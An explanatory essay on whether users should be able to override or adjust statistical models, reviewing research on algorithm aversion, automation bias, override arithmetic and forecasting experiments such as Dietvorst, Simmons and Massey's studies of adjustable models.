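# Control over algorithmic decisions: whether users should be able to overrule or adjust a model

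## What it means to control an algorithm's decision, and why people want to

Hospitals, banks, courts and welfare agencies use statistical models to predict outcomes such as whether a patient will fall ill again, a borrower will repay, or a defendant will return to court. Usually a person sees the model's estimate and then makes the decision. Researchers call the model an algorithm, whether it is a simple average or a large neural network. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl raised the question of how free the decision-maker should be to depart from the algorithm, in a book that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple formulas. The formulas did better, but many clinicians did not believe it, and the argument has continued since.

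In an invented example, a doctor has to decide whether a patient goes home today. A model estimates the patient's risk score, which is the chance that he will return as an emergency within a month, and the hospital's software recommends discharge whenever the score is below 10%. This patient's score is 6%, but the doctor disagrees with the recommendation because the patient's daughter, who cooks for him and sorts his pills, told the ward an hour ago that she is leaving town.

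The doctor could override the model by keeping him in, replacing its recommendation with the doctor's own decision. Or the doctor could adjust the model's output, raising the 6% to 15% because of the daughter. Some systems limit the size of adjustments. Override and adjustment are both forms of outcome control, which means having a say in how the model's output is used in the decision. A ward that allows either has a human in the loop, meaning a person who can review and change the output before it takes effect.

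Process control comes earlier and means having a say in how the model is built, such as its inputs, data or training method. The ward's doctors would have had some if the developers had asked them last year what was missing and then added a field for who looks after the patient at home. That field would change the score of every later patient whose carer leaves, without any doctor having to step in. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (Feddersen, 2024) reviews how firms correct their sales forecasts and cites findings that users who could choose the model or set its parameters were more satisfied and made fewer adjustments afterwards. These users were often good at avoiding the worst model, though they did not always pick the best.

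The patient, who has had no part in any of this, is the decision subject, the person the doctor's decision is about. He can challenge the decision through an appeal, which asks someone to review it after it has been made. European Union law gives people a right to human review in some cases. An appeal can bring out facts that nobody on the ward had, but only if the patient knows there is something to contest, and here it would probably come after he had gone home. The doctor's power to override doesn't replace an appeal, because it protects the patient only when the doctor chooses to use it on his behalf.

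### Perceived and effective control

Perceived control is how far users believe they can influence the output or the decision. Effective control is how far their actions change the output or the decision in the way they intend. Suppose the hospital lets doctors move a score by at most three percentage points. A doctor raises a score from 6% to 9% and sees the new figure on the screen, but the recommendation is still discharge. The doctor may feel a fair amount of control, but had some effective control over the score and none over the recommendation. Users can also have more control than they perceive. A doctor who wrongly thinks the recommendation is binding won't use the power to overrule it.

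Effective control can also make a decision worse. Feddersen tested this with food sales forecasts, using real data from Walmart. He planned to recruit 240 people through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, all of them working in management or sales or studying for such a job. Each participant played a product manager, approved 14-day forecasts for three products, and could earn a bonus for improving on the model. Each forecast was a sum of components. One forecast for Memorial Day 2016, a Monday, started with a general level of 72 units, subtracted 28.4 for the time of year and 16.5 for Mondays, and added 43.1 for the holiday, giving about 70.

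One group saw only the forecast and could drag any day's value up or down. A second group could do the same and also saw the parts of the forecast. The third could redraw the parts themselves, so that a change to the Monday effect moved every Monday in the forecast. This comes close to process control and gave users the most power over the output, but it also led to the most damaging adjustments, and the adjustments varied widely. Seeing the parts without being able to redraw them reduced the harmful adjustments. The group that saw no parts was the most satisfied. These users had no special training and little to go on beyond the sales history that the model already used, so the result may not carry over to experienced planners. But it does show that users' satisfaction with a control is poor evidence that the control works.

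### Why decision-makers want control

Many people want control for the same reason as the ward doctor, which is that they know something the model doesn't. Meehl's example was a formula that predicts whether people will go to the cinema. Anyone who learns that a particular person has just broken a leg should ignore the formula for that person, however accurate it is on average. Feddersen's review contains decent evidence that people have such knowledge at work. Blattberg and Hoch studied five companies and found that managers' forecasts accounted for about 25% of the variation that the statistical model had left unexplained, and that combining the two beat either alone. Edmundson and colleagues found that knowledge of the particular product made forecasts significantly more accurate, while knowledge of the industry alone did not.

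The same review describes a laboratory study by Goodwin and colleagues that gives grounds for caution. Participants kept acting on rumours that gave only the direction of a change and were right only 62.5% of the time. The broken-leg argument also applies only when the fact is missing from the model. If the discharge model already had an input for care at home, and someone had updated it, a doctor who raised the score because the daughter had left would count her departure twice, and a doctor who cannot see the inputs would not know whether this was happening.

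Decision-makers also answer for the result. In forecasting departments, according to Feddersen, this leads managers to adjust a forecast to show that they have looked at it or to appear competent, especially where nobody checks afterwards whether the adjustment helped. People also accept a forecast more readily as their own if they took part in making it, and some adjust forecasts to keep their skills alive in case the system fails. All of these motives can lead people to adjust a forecast even when the change doesn't improve it. Accountability can also lead people to give up control. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) gives the example of an employee who defers to an algorithm's projection to escape the personal consequences of being wrong. It also reports that people react more harshly to an algorithm's error than to a human one. Whether a decision-maker under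 scrutiny follows the model presumably depends on whether their superiors punish mistakes made by departing from it or mistakes made by following it.

A third reason is professional independence. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) defines domain-specific autonomy as the capacity to govern one's own actions within an area of skill or expertise. Judicial independence gives many judges a constitutional form of it. The behavioural evidence for this motive is indirect. In a study of forecasters that Feddersen cites, the people most inclined to adjust were those who had been in their present job longer, believed that outcomes depended on their own actions, or sought out challenges. This pattern could reflect a wish to exercise one's own judgement or real expertise, and the study cannot separate the two.

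Finally, the model may not reason the way the user does. *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs* (Dietvorst and Bartels, 2022) found that people expect algorithms, more than humans, to maximise some measured outcome. They object to that strategy when a choice trades one moral consideration against another, and they disapprove of algorithms making such choices. The doctor might feel the same about a score that counts only emergency returns, when sending a frail man home to an empty flat seems wrong whatever his odds of returning. The participants were consumers, however, and a professional who works with a model every day may come to see it differently.

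These reasons overlap with the causes that Burton, Stein and Jensen (2020), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithm Aversion in Augmented Decision Making*, drew from 61 peer-reviewed articles published between 1950 and 2018. They sorted the proposed causes of people's reluctance to use algorithms, and the proposed remedies, under five themes:

- Expectations and expertise: users come to the model with false expectations of what it can do, and lose faith when it errs.
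- Decision autonomy: users feel that they lack control.
- Incentivization: users have too little to gain from relying on the model.
- Cognitive compatibility: the model fits badly with the way its users think.
- Divergent rationalities: user and model work to different standards of what a good decision is, as when one relies on rules of thumb suited to an uncertain world and the other on optimisation over known probabilities.

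Only the second theme is about control itself. An override button does not correct a false expectation or give a user a reason to care about accuracy, though it lets people act on those problems by discarding the output. Burton and colleagues stress that the themes depend on one another, so an organisation that sees more use after giving people more control cannot tell from that increase which cause the control removed.

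### How much control people will trade for a better result

Almost everybody values control, so asking people whether they do tells us little. In *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) measured how much people value it when the quality of the outcome also varies. Each participant compared a human expert with an algorithm. Each of the two could offer a good or a modest outcome, and could either leave the final say to the participant or take the decision automatically. This gave 16 combinations, and each participant saw one. Participants then rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

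In the first experiment, British adults imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income. In the second, they had £1 of real money to invest, and those who chose a decision-maker that offered control got buttons to buy and to abort. The third experiment was about dating, and the benefit was the accuracy of the match. The table gives the share of total variation in preference that each factor accounted for, first when the algorithm offered it and then when the human did.

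| Experiment | Participants | Outcomes on offer | Effect of the better outcome | Effect of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investing, imagined | 211 | 21% or 3% return | 25.5% / 20.1% | 1.4% / 2.0% |
| Investing, £1 stake | 210 | 21% or 3% return | 24.8% / 21.4% | 0.5% / 0.0%, neither significant |
| Dating, imagined | 210 | 95% or 75% accuracy | 10.1% / 7.5% | 14.8% / 13.3% |

When money was at stake, people chose the higher return, and control made no detectable difference. In the dating experiment, control mattered more than accuracy. On a scale with a midpoint of 4, where higher numbers meant a preference for the algorithm, the average was 5.55 when only the algorithm offered the final say and 2.22 when only the human did. There was little sign of a general dislike of algorithms. Neither investment experiment found a significant preference for the human, and the dating experiment found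 a small one (an average of 3.5).

Schaap and colleagues conclude that agency is a crucial issue for users at the moment of decision. Their own second experiment sits awkwardly with that. It is also a weak test in either direction. The sample was large enough to catch a medium-sized effect, so an effect as small as the one in the imagined version could have slipped through, and the most anyone stood to gain was 21 pence. (The abstract speaks of 841 participants in all, while the three samples add up to 631.)

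In an earlier series of experiments by the same three researchers, each of 1,192 participants read about only one decision-maker, human or algorithmic, and rated how acceptable its decision was. In the first of two investment experiments, having the final say raised acceptance from 4.58 to 5.41 on a seven-point scale, while a promised return of 20% instead of 2% raised it from 4.68 to 5.32. Control therefore raised acceptance slightly more than a tenfold return did when people judged one decision-maker alone, but the return mattered much more when they could compare two offers. An employee who deals with a single system at work is closer to the earlier design, and may object to losing control more strongly than the side-by-side results suggest.

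All these participants were deciding about their own money and evenings. They were both the users and the people affected by the decisions, so they received the benefit for which they gave up control. A doctor who gives up control loses something personally, while the benefit goes to the patient.

### Two opposite errors

Algorithm aversion is reluctance to use a model even when it is more accurate than the alternative. Automation bias is the opposite error, following a machine's output too readily, including when it is wrong. The ward doctor shows algorithm aversion by keeping patients in on hunches that are worse than the score, and automation bias by sending the man home because the screen recommended it. Sunstein and Gaffe point out that people also use the term "algorithm aversion" when nobody knows whether the model or the human is more accurate, or when the human is more accurate.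 In the last case, reluctance to use the model appears to be correct.

The term "algorithm aversion" became common after experiments in 2015 in which people abandoned a model after seeing it make mistakes. Many later writers took these experiments as proof that people distrust algorithms in general. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) tested whether people distrust algorithms when they have not seen them make mistakes. Participants made an estimate, received advice and then made a second estimate. The researchers calculated the weight participants gave the advice by dividing the change in their estimate by the difference between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who guesses 143 pounds, is advised 163 and settles on 153 has given the advice a weight of 50%.

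Participants all received the same number as advice, labeled as coming from either an algorithm or other people. When guessing how heavy a person was from a photograph, they gave the advice a weight of 45% if they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% if they thought it came from other people. The weights were 37% and 21% for predicting the chart positions of pop songs, and 38% and 26% for predicting how attractive one stranger would find another. On average, 119 researchers in the field wrongly predicted that people in the attractiveness task would give more weight to the advice labeled as coming from other people.

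In those tasks, participants had the final say. Another experiment gave them less control by having them choose whether their bonus would depend on the algorithm's estimate or a human one. The algorithm was chosen by 88% of people when the alternative was another participant's estimate, but by only 66% when it was their own. The drop suggests that some apparent distrust of algorithms is confidence in one's own judgment. Professionals seemed to have more of this confidence. Seventy people who worked in US national security discounted advice of every kind, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of lay people who had received the same advice.

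Participants in Logg and colleagues' study preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's, but most still relied on it too little. In one version, the advice was the average of 314 people's estimates, so it made sense for participants to replace their own guess with it. On average, they moved about a third of the way toward it. Their preference for the algorithm is therefore weak evidence that automation bias is the main danger, though Logg and colleagues cite earlier work in which people kept agreeing with a computer system after seeing it err.

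The advice in most of these tasks was also very good (163 pounds for a man who weighed 164, for example), so relying on it heavily was bound to look wise. But one forecast gave a 12% chance that a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of 2016, and on 29 December one did. A participant who ignored the algorithm on that question was better off. To tell whether people rely on a model too much or too little, one has to know how often it was wrong in the cases where they departed from it, as well as how much weight they gave it.

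### When an override helps

Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 yes/no decisions right, and a user overrides 100 of them. Because there are only two possible answers, each override either corrects an error or introduces one. If the model was wrong in 30 of the 100, the user corrects 30 errors and introduces 70, so accuracy falls from 80% to 76%. If it was wrong in 60, the user corrects 60 and introduces 40, so accuracy rises to 82%.

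In general, if a user overrides *k* decisions and the model was wrong in *m* of them, the number of right decisions changes by

*m* − (*k* − *m*) = 2*m* − *k*.

This is positive only when *m* is more than half of *k*. So if both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the model must be wrong in more than half of the overridden cases for overriding to help.

That standard is hard to meet, and it gets harder as the model improves. This model is wrong a fifth of the time, so a user who picked 100 cases blindly would find about 20 errors, and accuracy would fall to 74%. The user who found 30 found 50% more errors than chance would, but still lowered accuracy. To improve on a model that is right 95% of the time, a user has to pick cases in which errors are more than ten times as common as usual.

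The rule changes a little for other kinds of output. With three or more possible answers, the user may replace one wrong answer with another, so they need a hit rate higher than one half. With a number, such as a sales forecast, an adjustment reduces the error when the true value lies past the halfway point between the old figure and the new one. A small adjustment in the right direction is therefore fairly safe, but a large one can overshoot the true value by enough to increase the error.

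Mistakes seldom cost the same. Let *M* be the cost of sending home a patient who should have stayed, and *F* the cost of keeping one who could have gone. Let *p* be the chance that discharge is a mistake, given everything the doctor knows. Keeping the patient in avoids *M* with probability *p* and wastes *F* with probability 1 − *p*, so overriding a recommendation to discharge pays when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or

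*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is again one half. If a wrong discharge is nine times as bad as a wasted bed, the threshold is one in ten, the one the hospital in the example used. The doctor can then justify keeping the man if the daughter's departure raises his chance of coming back from 6% to more than 10%, even if his return is still unlikely. But to send home a patient whom the model would keep, the doctor should be more than 90% sure that the recommendation is wrong.

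Accuracy can then fall while decisions improve. If the user who overrode 100 cases and was right in only 30 had changed a discharge to a stay every time, then at a ratio of nine to one, the user would have avoided 30 mistakes worth 270 beds and wasted 70 beds. An evaluation that counted only correct decisions would have recorded a loss of four percentage points.

Some designs seem to help users choose which cases to adjust. Feddersen cites work by Goodwin in which forecasters who had to request an adjustment explicitly or give a reason for it made fewer harmful adjustments and still made the beneficial ones. But tighter restrictions can lead to larger, more harmful adjustments.

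It can be hard to find out whether a particular user clears the threshold. Once the doctor keeps the man in hospital, nobody learns how he would have fared at home. Logg and colleagues note the same difficulty in hiring, where an employer never sees how a rejected candidate would have done. Sales forecasts are easier to check, because the sales figures come in whether or not the manager changed the forecast, and anyone can then compare the two.

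## Forecasters who could change a model's answer

Forecasts suit experiments on control because the researcher already knows the true figures and can pay people for coming close to them. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey used forecasting tasks in the 2015 experiments that made "algorithm aversion" a common term. Participants had to rely entirely on a model's forecasts or entirely on a human's. Most of those who knew nothing about the model's record chose the model. Those who had seen it make mistakes were much more likely to choose the human, even if they had watched the model do better and accepted that it was more accurate on average. According to Dietvorst's dissertation, *Algorithm Aversion*, people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake.

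Almost every model makes mistakes that its users will eventually see, so a reaction like this could keep people from using even very good models. The 2015 participants thought algorithms were better at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently, and that humans were better at learning from mistakes and spotting exceptions. So if people mainly fear that a rigid model will mishandle an exception that a person would have spotted, they might accept the model once they can correct it.

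Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested this idea in three studies in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. Their earlier working paper with the same title had four. Study 1 is the same in both, but the journal article omits the working paper's Study 2, about airline passengers, and renumbers Studies 3 and 4 as Studies 2 and 3.

### The task and the choice

The first study took place in a university laboratory with 288 people, whose average age was 22. Each participant forecast the percentiles that 20 real high-school seniors had scored on a standardised maths test. (A student at the 70th percentile did better than 70% of those who took the test.) Participants saw nine facts about each student and could also use a statistical model that analysts had built from data on thousands of seniors. The model used only these nine facts, and participants learned that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles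 on average.

The task was hard, so the model's average error is better than it sounds. If the students' scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100, guessing 50 for every student would give an average error of 25. Participants earned a $5 bonus if their forecasts were within 5 percentiles on average, and $1 less for each further 5 percentiles of error. A forecaster who matched the model's stated average error would have earned $2.

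The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four arrangements:

- No change: participants chose between using only the model's forecasts and using only their own.
- Adjust by 10: participants faced the same choice, but those who chose the model could move each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles.
- Change 10: those who chose the model could replace 10 of its 20 forecasts with any figure they liked.
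- Use freely: participants saw the model's forecast for each student and could give it as much or as little weight as they wanted.

In the first three arrangements, people chose whether to use the model before they started forecasting, and anyone who turned it down never saw its figures. The free-use group had no such choice, and everyone in it saw the model's figure before entering their own.

Only 32% of participants chose the model when they could not change it. The table shows uptake (the share of people who chose to use the model) in this study, the working paper's airline study and the later study that varied the size of the limit.

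| Experiment | Participants | Fixed model | Limited adjustment to every forecast | Free replacement of 10 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores, laboratory | 288 | 32% | 76% (up to 10 percentiles) | 73% |
| Airline passengers, online | 1,040 | 47% | 75% (up to 5 ranks) | 77% |
| Test scores, online | 816 | 47% | 71% (up to 10 percentiles), 71% (up to 5), 68% (up to 2) | not offered |

Everywhere, around 70% to 75% of people accepted the adjustable model. The effect looks largest in the laboratory because so few people there accepted the fixed model. To predict how much an adjustable model would raise use among its own staff, a firm would therefore need to know how many of them would accept a fixed one.

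### Some control or a lot of it

When the limit shrank from 10 percentiles to 2, uptake fell by three percentage points, which could easily be chance. But allowing adjustments of up to 2 percentiles instead of none raised uptake by 21 points. If people valued control according to how much it let them change, uptake should have climbed steadily with the limit. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that participants wanted some control over the forecast rather than greater control. In a supplementary experiment, uptake was similarly insensitive to how many forecasts people could replace.

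Participants also left much of their allowed adjustment unused. Those with a limit of 10 percentiles moved the forecasts by 5.00 on average, those with a limit of 5 by 2.61, and those with a limit of 2 by 1.33. In the laboratory, people who could replace 10 forecasts replaced 8.54 on average, and only 39% replaced all 10.

The researchers were surprised that people with tight limits did not use nearly all of the adjustment they were allowed, since others chose to move the forecasts by 5 percentiles when they could. Suppose the adjustments people wanted to make were spread evenly between 0 and 10 percentiles, with an average of 5. If the limits merely cut off larger adjustments, the average would be 3.75 under a limit of 5 and 1.8 under a limit of 2. The actual averages were well below these. Participants may have taken the limit as a guide to a normal adjustment and picked something in the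 middle. If so, they had no firm idea of how far wrong the model was, and the limit influenced how much they wanted to adjust it.

The response may also have been flat because each participant saw only one limit, and saw it before making any forecasts. Someone who reads "up to 2 percentiles" with nothing to compare it with may not notice how little that is. People choosing between a limit of 2 and a limit of 10 might well have preferred the larger one, much as participants in the study by Schaap and colleagues weighed control differently when they could compare two offers.

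The wording may also have mattered. To show that they understood, participants with a fixed model had to type that they would not be able to change its estimates, while the others typed that they could. Simmons told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own publication, that the important thing is to avoid presenting the choice as all or nothing. If he is right, part of the effect comes from removing an unattractive commitment, and any small exception might have removed it too.

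The effect does not seem to be specific to algorithms. In a supplementary experiment with 2,014 observations, participants chose between their own forecasts and those of either the model or another non-expert. The option to adjust by 5 percentiles raised uptake of the model's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and of the other person's from 21% to 41%. People seem reluctant to commit in advance to any source they know will sometimes be wrong. This weakens the idea that control overcomes a distrust specific to machines, but letting people adjust forecasts remains just as practical a remedy.

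The size of the limit may still matter somewhat. With about 200 people in each group, the three-point gap between the limits of 10 and 2 has a margin of error of roughly nine points either way. The researchers tested no limits outside that range, and they say that a limit of 1 might have put more people off and a limit of 20 might have attracted more. Almost 30% of participants refused the model even with a limit of 10, and some of them may have wanted more control.

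### Accuracy

Groups that could adjust the model made smaller errors than groups that could not, both in the laboratory and in the study that varied the limit. The gain came from people who would otherwise have rejected the model and forecast alone, usually poorly. It did not come from the adjustments themselves, which Dietvorst and colleagues say often made the model's forecasts worse.

In the second round of the journal's Study 3, people who used the model unchanged missed by 18.20 percentiles on average, those who adjusted it by up to 10 percentiles missed by 17.90, those who used it freely missed by 20.25, and those who forecast alone missed by 24.50. People forecasting alone did about as well as would be expected from guessing 50 for every student.

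These errors can be combined with the choices in Study 2 for a rough estimate of the trade-off. If a share *u* of people use the model with an average error of *a*, and the rest forecast alone with an average error of *h*, the group's average error is

*ua* + (1 − *u*)*h*.

With a fixed model and 47% uptake, the average error is 0.47 × 18.2 + 0.53 × 24.5, or about 21.5 percentiles. With an adjustable model and 70% uptake, it is 0.70 × 17.9 + 0.30 × 24.5, or about 19.9. If the 70% had made errors as large as those of the free users, the average would have returned to 21.5, erasing the gain. The exact figures don't mean much, because the calculation combines two samples and people chose their own methods. But it shows how higher uptake can offset some harm from adjustments, and roughly when it no longer can.

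Limiting the size of adjustments also limits the damage they can do, since moving a forecast by 2 percentiles can add at most 2 percentiles to its error. Even if everyone in the 2-percentile group had moved every forecast by the full amount in the wrong direction, the group would have done about as well as the group with the fixed model.

Limiting the number of changes does not offer the same protection. In the airline study, people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, forecast US states' ranks by number of departing airline passengers. The model missed by 4.3 ranks on average. Participants who could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts chose the model far more often than those who could not change any, but they were no more accurate overall.

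Dietvorst and colleagues found two causes of the weak performance among participants who could change ten of the model's forecasts. First, some who accepted the model changed its forecasts a lot, so even this group's performance was mediocre. The average change across the ten forecasts was 4.17 ranks, compared with 1.83 for people who could adjust every forecast by up to 5. Second, those who rejected the model made larger errors, missing by 9.02 ranks on average, compared with 7.70 for people who rejected a model they could not change. Only 23% of people rejected a model that they could partly overrule, and the researchers suspect that these were the more careless forecasters. The second cause therefore reflects who ended up in the group, and is weak evidence about whether replacing the model's forecasts is a bad idea.

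Of these arrangements, replacing a few forecasts outright is closest to what a judge or doctor does when overriding a model, so the result matters outside forecasting. But the laboratory participants had no information that the model lacked. The airline participants could have learned slightly more than the model from a state's name, if they knew which states have large hub airports. Professionals often know much more than the model. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research by Fildes and others on supply-chain companies, where experts' large adjustments reduced error and their small ones were unnecessary. A tight limit on the size of adjustments would have blocked the helpful ones and allowed the unnecessary ones.

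### After a first round of forecasts

People made all these choices before they had worked with the model, but the 2015 experiments had found that people become averse to a model after they see it fail. Study 3 in the journal article therefore had two rounds of 10 forecasts. In the first round, the researchers assigned 818 online participants to use the model's forecasts unchanged, adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, or use them freely. Nobody could refuse the model. Participants then learned how far off their forecasts had been and chose a method for the second round.

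Control did not improve accuracy in the first round. The group that used the model unchanged did slightly better than the group with limited adjustment and significantly better than the group that could adjust it freely. Little money was at stake, with average bonuses of 19, 19 and 18 cents respectively. Everyone had to use the model, so control could not increase uptake. If an employer can require staff to follow a model that is better than they are, on cases where they have no extra information, these results give no reason to let them adjust it for the sake of accuracy. The remaining reasons concern how staff feel and what they do next. Massey told Knowledge at Wharton that an organisation that imposes a model on a take-it-or-leave-it basis will face a revolt.

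People who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with their method, and those with a limit of 10 were as satisfied as those with no limit. Confidence in the method's accuracy did not differ significantly. When participants chose again, more than 80% of each group decided to use the model in some way, although all of them had now seen it err. The most popular choice was to adjust it. Limited adjustment was about as popular as free use. Of those who had worked under the limit, 53% chose it again, and 51% of the free users did the same.

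Having control also made some people more willing to give it up. In the second round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not. Those who had been able to adjust it also had more confidence in the model relative to themselves. Massey described something similar in graduate admissions. Schools that could freely rearrange a model's ranking of applicants were sceptical at first but ended up following it almost entirely. This is an anecdote from someone who supplied the advice, but it suggests that control might let people find out how good their own judgement is.

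The experiment does not fully separate the effect of control from the effect of practice. Participants who used the model unchanged made no forecasts of their own, so they got no feedback on their ability. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that this may have led them to overestimate it. Only looking at the model's forecasts could also have made the task dull, which would explain some of their lower satisfaction. A group that made its own forecasts alongside the fixed model, and saw its scores, would have separated the two effects.

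The working paper had made a bolder claim, that control makes people more forgiving of errors. Its evidence was that, after the results came in, satisfaction fell significantly only among participants who couldn't adjust the model. The journal version leaves these ratings out of the main text. Participants had also read about two other methods before giving their second rating, so the researchers could not tell whether people were reacting to the errors or to the alternatives. The claim about forgiveness is therefore less well supported than the finding about continued use.

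### A partial replication, and control over how the model is built

Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in a paper also titled *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, repeated the test of outcome control on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, another platform for recruiting study participants online. They only partly confirmed the earlier findings and drew attention to problems of reproducibility. An earlier version of the work, *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022), also discusses how hard it is to replicate crowdsourced studies of people working with algorithms.

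The results of such studies probably depend heavily on who takes part and how carefully they read. In the original two-round study, 206 people failed a check that they were reading the instructions, and another 208 quit before finishing their forecasts. The researchers replaced them to reach their sample of 818. Dropout did not differ significantly between the groups, so it probably didn't create the effect. But a different platform or a different check could easily bring in people who respond more or less strongly to the offer of control.

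Other evidence supports the original finding, including a 2025 replication, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, in which people could also see how the model worked. *Interaction Context is Key*, a meta-analysis of 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion, found an average effect of 0.23 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small. Changes to the setting in which people and algorithms interact had the largest effect, at 0.55, but that category is too broad to show how much adjustable forecasts contribute. Uptake doubled in the first laboratory study, but the small average effect is a reason not to expect the same from every remedy.

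Cheng and Chouldechova tested process control as well as adjustments to the output. Some participants could choose the training algorithm, the procedure that derives a model from past data, and some could choose the input factors, the facts the model would take into account. Choosing the training algorithm reduced aversion, but choosing the inputs did not. Giving people both process and outcome control worked no better than giving them either one.

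This result is odd if people want control in order to improve the forecast. Most adults have some idea of which facts might matter in a prediction, but few online workers can say which training procedure will produce the more accurate model, so the choice that helped was probably the one participants were less able to make well. Perhaps picking an algorithm feels like picking an adviser, while picking inputs reminds people of everything the model leaves out. Whatever the reason, the result counts against the simplest reading of the original experiments, that any amount of control is enough.

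Some control over the model made forecasters more likely to use it, but more control did not increase use further, whether that meant a looser limit on adjustments or a second kind of control.

### Is a limit of 2 percentiles useful?

Participants who could change the model's forecasts by at most 2 percentiles had very little control over accuracy and could not have corrected a serious mistake. The model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average, so even someone who always moved the forecast the full 2 percentiles in the right direction could reduce the average error only to about 15.5. Participants moved the forecast by 1.33 percentiles on average. If they had picked the right direction 60% of the time and never overshot, they would have cut the average error by about a quarter of a percentile, while the bonus changed in steps of 5 percentiles.

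On this view, limited control serves mainly to reassure users, and Simmons comes close to saying so. He suggested to Knowledge at Wharton that people would be more willing to ride in a self-driving car if there were some difficult and unusual way to take over, even if they also heard that nobody ever needed it. Such a control could reassure people without being used, but it might make them just as willing to accept a bad model. The models in the experiments were more accurate than their users, so greater use of the models also improved accuracy. None of the experiments tested whether an adjustment of 2 percentiles would persuade people to accept a model worse than their own judgement, but nothing in the explanation suggests that it wouldn't. If it did, the same design would produce automation bias. It could also leave employees answerable for forecasts they could barely change.

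The case for calling the small adjustment useful is that people who had it made smaller errors and earned more than people who had none. They knew the exact limit and had typed it out before choosing, so they weren't deceived. Massey argues that adjustments mostly degrade a good model, so an organisation should look for the smallest amount of control that still gets people to use the model. Simmons adds that people will then follow the algorithm almost completely, which is much better than ignoring it. Dietvorst and colleagues accept the small errors that adjustment introduces in order to avoid the larger errors that people make alone.

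That argument is convincing for the task they studied, where participants had the same nine facts as the model and, on average, used them less well. Larger adjustments could have achieved little, and reassurance was useful because it led people to the better forecast. The argument is much weaker when the user knows something the model doesn't. The original studies involved students and online workers, and the researchers say that tight limits may not help forecasters who have important information of their own. They name professional forecasters as the people to study next.

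Small adjustments can also matter more when a forecast feeds into a decision with a cut-off. In the hospital that discharges patients below a risk of 10%, a doctor who could move scores by 2 percentage points would be able to change the recommendation for a patient at 9%, where the model gives little reason to prefer one decision to the other. But the doctor could raise the score of the man at 6% whose daughter is leaving town only to 8%, so the recommendation would still be to discharge him.

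## Students who could correct a recommendation and made it less accurate

In the original experiments, letting people adjust the model improved accuracy because more of them then chose it over their own forecasts, which were usually worse. In *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 292 participants instead chose between equally accurate forecasts from a model and from another person.

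Just over half of the participants were students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, and the average age was 24. Participants predicted the maths percentiles of 20 American high-school students, using the same nine facts and the same model as in the earlier experiments. The human forecasts came from Americans on Mechanical Turk. Sele and Chugunova offered another person's forecast, rather than the participant's own, so that overconfidence would not be mistaken for distrust of algorithms. They selected forecasts so that the human and the model never differed by more than 2 percentiles, and told participants that each source missed by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

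Participants chose a source before each block of five students. For 108 of them, the forecast from that source automatically became their answer. The other 184 saw a forecast already filled in and could submit it or change it to any figure. In this group, the researchers switched the source 40% of the time to test whether people were better at correcting a source they had picked themselves, and found that they were not. An accurate forecast could earn up to 15 Swiss francs, but nobody received feedback on accuracy during the task.

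Under full delegation, 66% of choices favoured the algorithm, and letting students adjust its predictions raised this by 7 percentage points. Students who could adjust were also more confident in the predictions they submitted, at 48 out of 100 compared with 41 for those who could not. Their predictions were slightly less accurate, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles compared with 17.4 under delegation. The error was about 3% larger, and a difference at least this large would occur about one time in 25 if adjusting had no effect. The rise in confidence without any gain in accuracy is probably the more useful finding.

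Participants changed 63% of the recommendations, and those changes averaged about 11 percentiles. They changed the algorithm's recommendations as often as the human ones, but by nearly a percentile less. Sele and Chugunova interpret this as automation bias. The term does not fit well, since most of these participants would have been more accurate if they had left the forecasts alone.

By a rough calculation, the students' adjustments showed little skill. Suppose the errors in the recommendations were spread evenly from 0 to 35 percentiles, which gives about the right average, and the students moved 63% of the forecasts by 11 percentiles in a random direction. For errors above 11, the good and bad moves would cancel out. For smaller errors, even a move in the right direction could overshoot, so the overall average error would rise by about 1.1 percentiles. The actual rise was 0.6, but that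 figure is too uncertain to show that the students did better than chance.

### Whether anyone could have seen the large errors

Sele and Chugunova also looked at the least accurate quarter of the recommendations, which missed the true score by at least 26 percentiles. Participants adjusted 60% of these, compared with 64% of the rest. Their adjustments were also smaller, at 9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3. Sele and Chugunova conclude that human monitors fail to act as an "emergency brake".

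A person overseeing a model can prevent its errors only if they can tell when a recommendation is wrong. A student whose nine facts suggest the 50th percentile might score at the 80th because an aunt has been teaching her maths. The model would make a large error, and nothing in the profile would reveal it. Participants had the same nine facts as the model, so they could have spotted the model's errors only by interpreting those facts better than it did. If they couldn't, they would have adjusted good and bad recommendations about equally often, which is close to what happened.

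That leaves the gap of four percentage points and the smaller adjustments. All participants saw the same 20 students in the same order, so the worst quarter of the recommendations concerned only about five students. Participants were also less likely to change very high or very low recommendations. If a few of those five students had such recommendations, the gap could appear even if no one misjudged the size of an error. Sele and Chugunova got the same result with other definitions of a large error, but these relied on the same 20 students.

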